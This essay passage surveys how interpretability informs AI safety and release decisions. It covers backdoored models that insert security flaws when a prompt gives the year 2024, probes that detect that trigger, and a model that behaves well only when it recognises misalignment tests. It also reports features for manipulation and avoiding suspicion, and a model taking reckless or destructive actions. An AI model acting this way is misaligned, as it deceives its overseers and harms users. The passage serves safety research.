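*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one of the clearest successes. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this habit. MacDiarmid and colleagues then trained probes to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether the habit had been triggered. Because researchers had planted the trigger, they knew the right answers. Given one triggered and one untriggered case, a probe would score the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time.

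The probe showed when the habit was active, but not how the network turned a date into a security flaw or how to remove the habit. *ObserverBench* (2026) recommends that, before crediting an internal signal, researchers check whether the model's inputs or outputs alone would predict just as well. Here, anyone who knew the trigger could have searched the prompt for the year, so a probe is most useful when nobody knows the trigger.

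Anthropic more directly tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it recognised the company's misalignment tests, on which it had scored 0%. If so, suppressing the model's test awareness should have increased misbehaviour, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. That is strong evidence that the 0% score was misleading. But the DeepMind team, which praises this work, says it only partially corrected for test awareness, so 8% may not be the model's true rate. The experiment also doesn't explain why the model misbehaved in those cases.

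Explanations of whole algorithms have been less reliable, even for small networks. Researchers trained small networks on group operations, which describe, among other things, how rotations combine. One team published an explanation of the networks' algorithm in 2023. Another team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave one that covered both.

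### What a search that finds nothing can show

Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis is most needed for questions that tests can't settle, such as whether a model lacks a dangerous ability, since a test can only show that an ability is present. But they report that current methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour, and finding nothing in a search of part of a model is only weak evidence that the ability is absent.

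Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model contains a mechanism for deceiving people. They examine a fraction c of its computation and find nothing. If the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere, and they would recognise it on sight, the remaining chance is

0.1(1 − c) / (1 − 0.1c)

| Share of the computation examined | Remaining chance of a deceptive mechanism |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% |
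| 30% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Researchers can do better than this by looking in the most likely places first, but they can also do worse, because a feature with a harmless-sounding label may contribute to deception. Covering more of a model takes a lot of computing. Barez and colleagues report that training one kind of tool for tracing features can take thousands of hours on specialised chips for a model with 9 billion weights, and the largest models have far more. Most current methods for tracing a computation also explain only how a model chose a single word or part of a word, while a harmful plan may develop over thousands of them.

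In their survey, Barez and colleagues suggest that partial understanding of a model, with good behavioural safeguards, may be enough to release it for general services, though perhaps not where the stakes are high. They also call the usual assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

### Internal evidence in release decisions

Anthropic now reports evidence from inside its models in the system cards it publishes with new releases. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section analysing the model's internals, including large-scale monitoring of its activity during training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that section, researchers found features for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing.

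Interpretability also contributed to the assessment of Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic reported that the model was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests, and that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. But in the company's later simulated cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm in about twice as many runs as Opus 4.8. The June assessment had identified the right kind of fault, but it gave little idea of how much the two models would differ in that exercise.

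Other release decisions rely heavily on comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new worrying traits. This is a reasonable argument if the new model resembles the old one in every way that matters, but developers can be wrong about that, as the designers of Sleipner A were about their platform's resemblance to earlier ones.

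In September, Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace a rare expert in designing new ones. It held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and released the model with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

A decision-maker using Barrett and colleagues' method could accept reasoning like this without knowing the model's algorithms, but would need to understand the safeguards well enough to say what would make them fail. This is easier when the safeguards have to stop a novice from misusing the model than when they have to stop the model itself.
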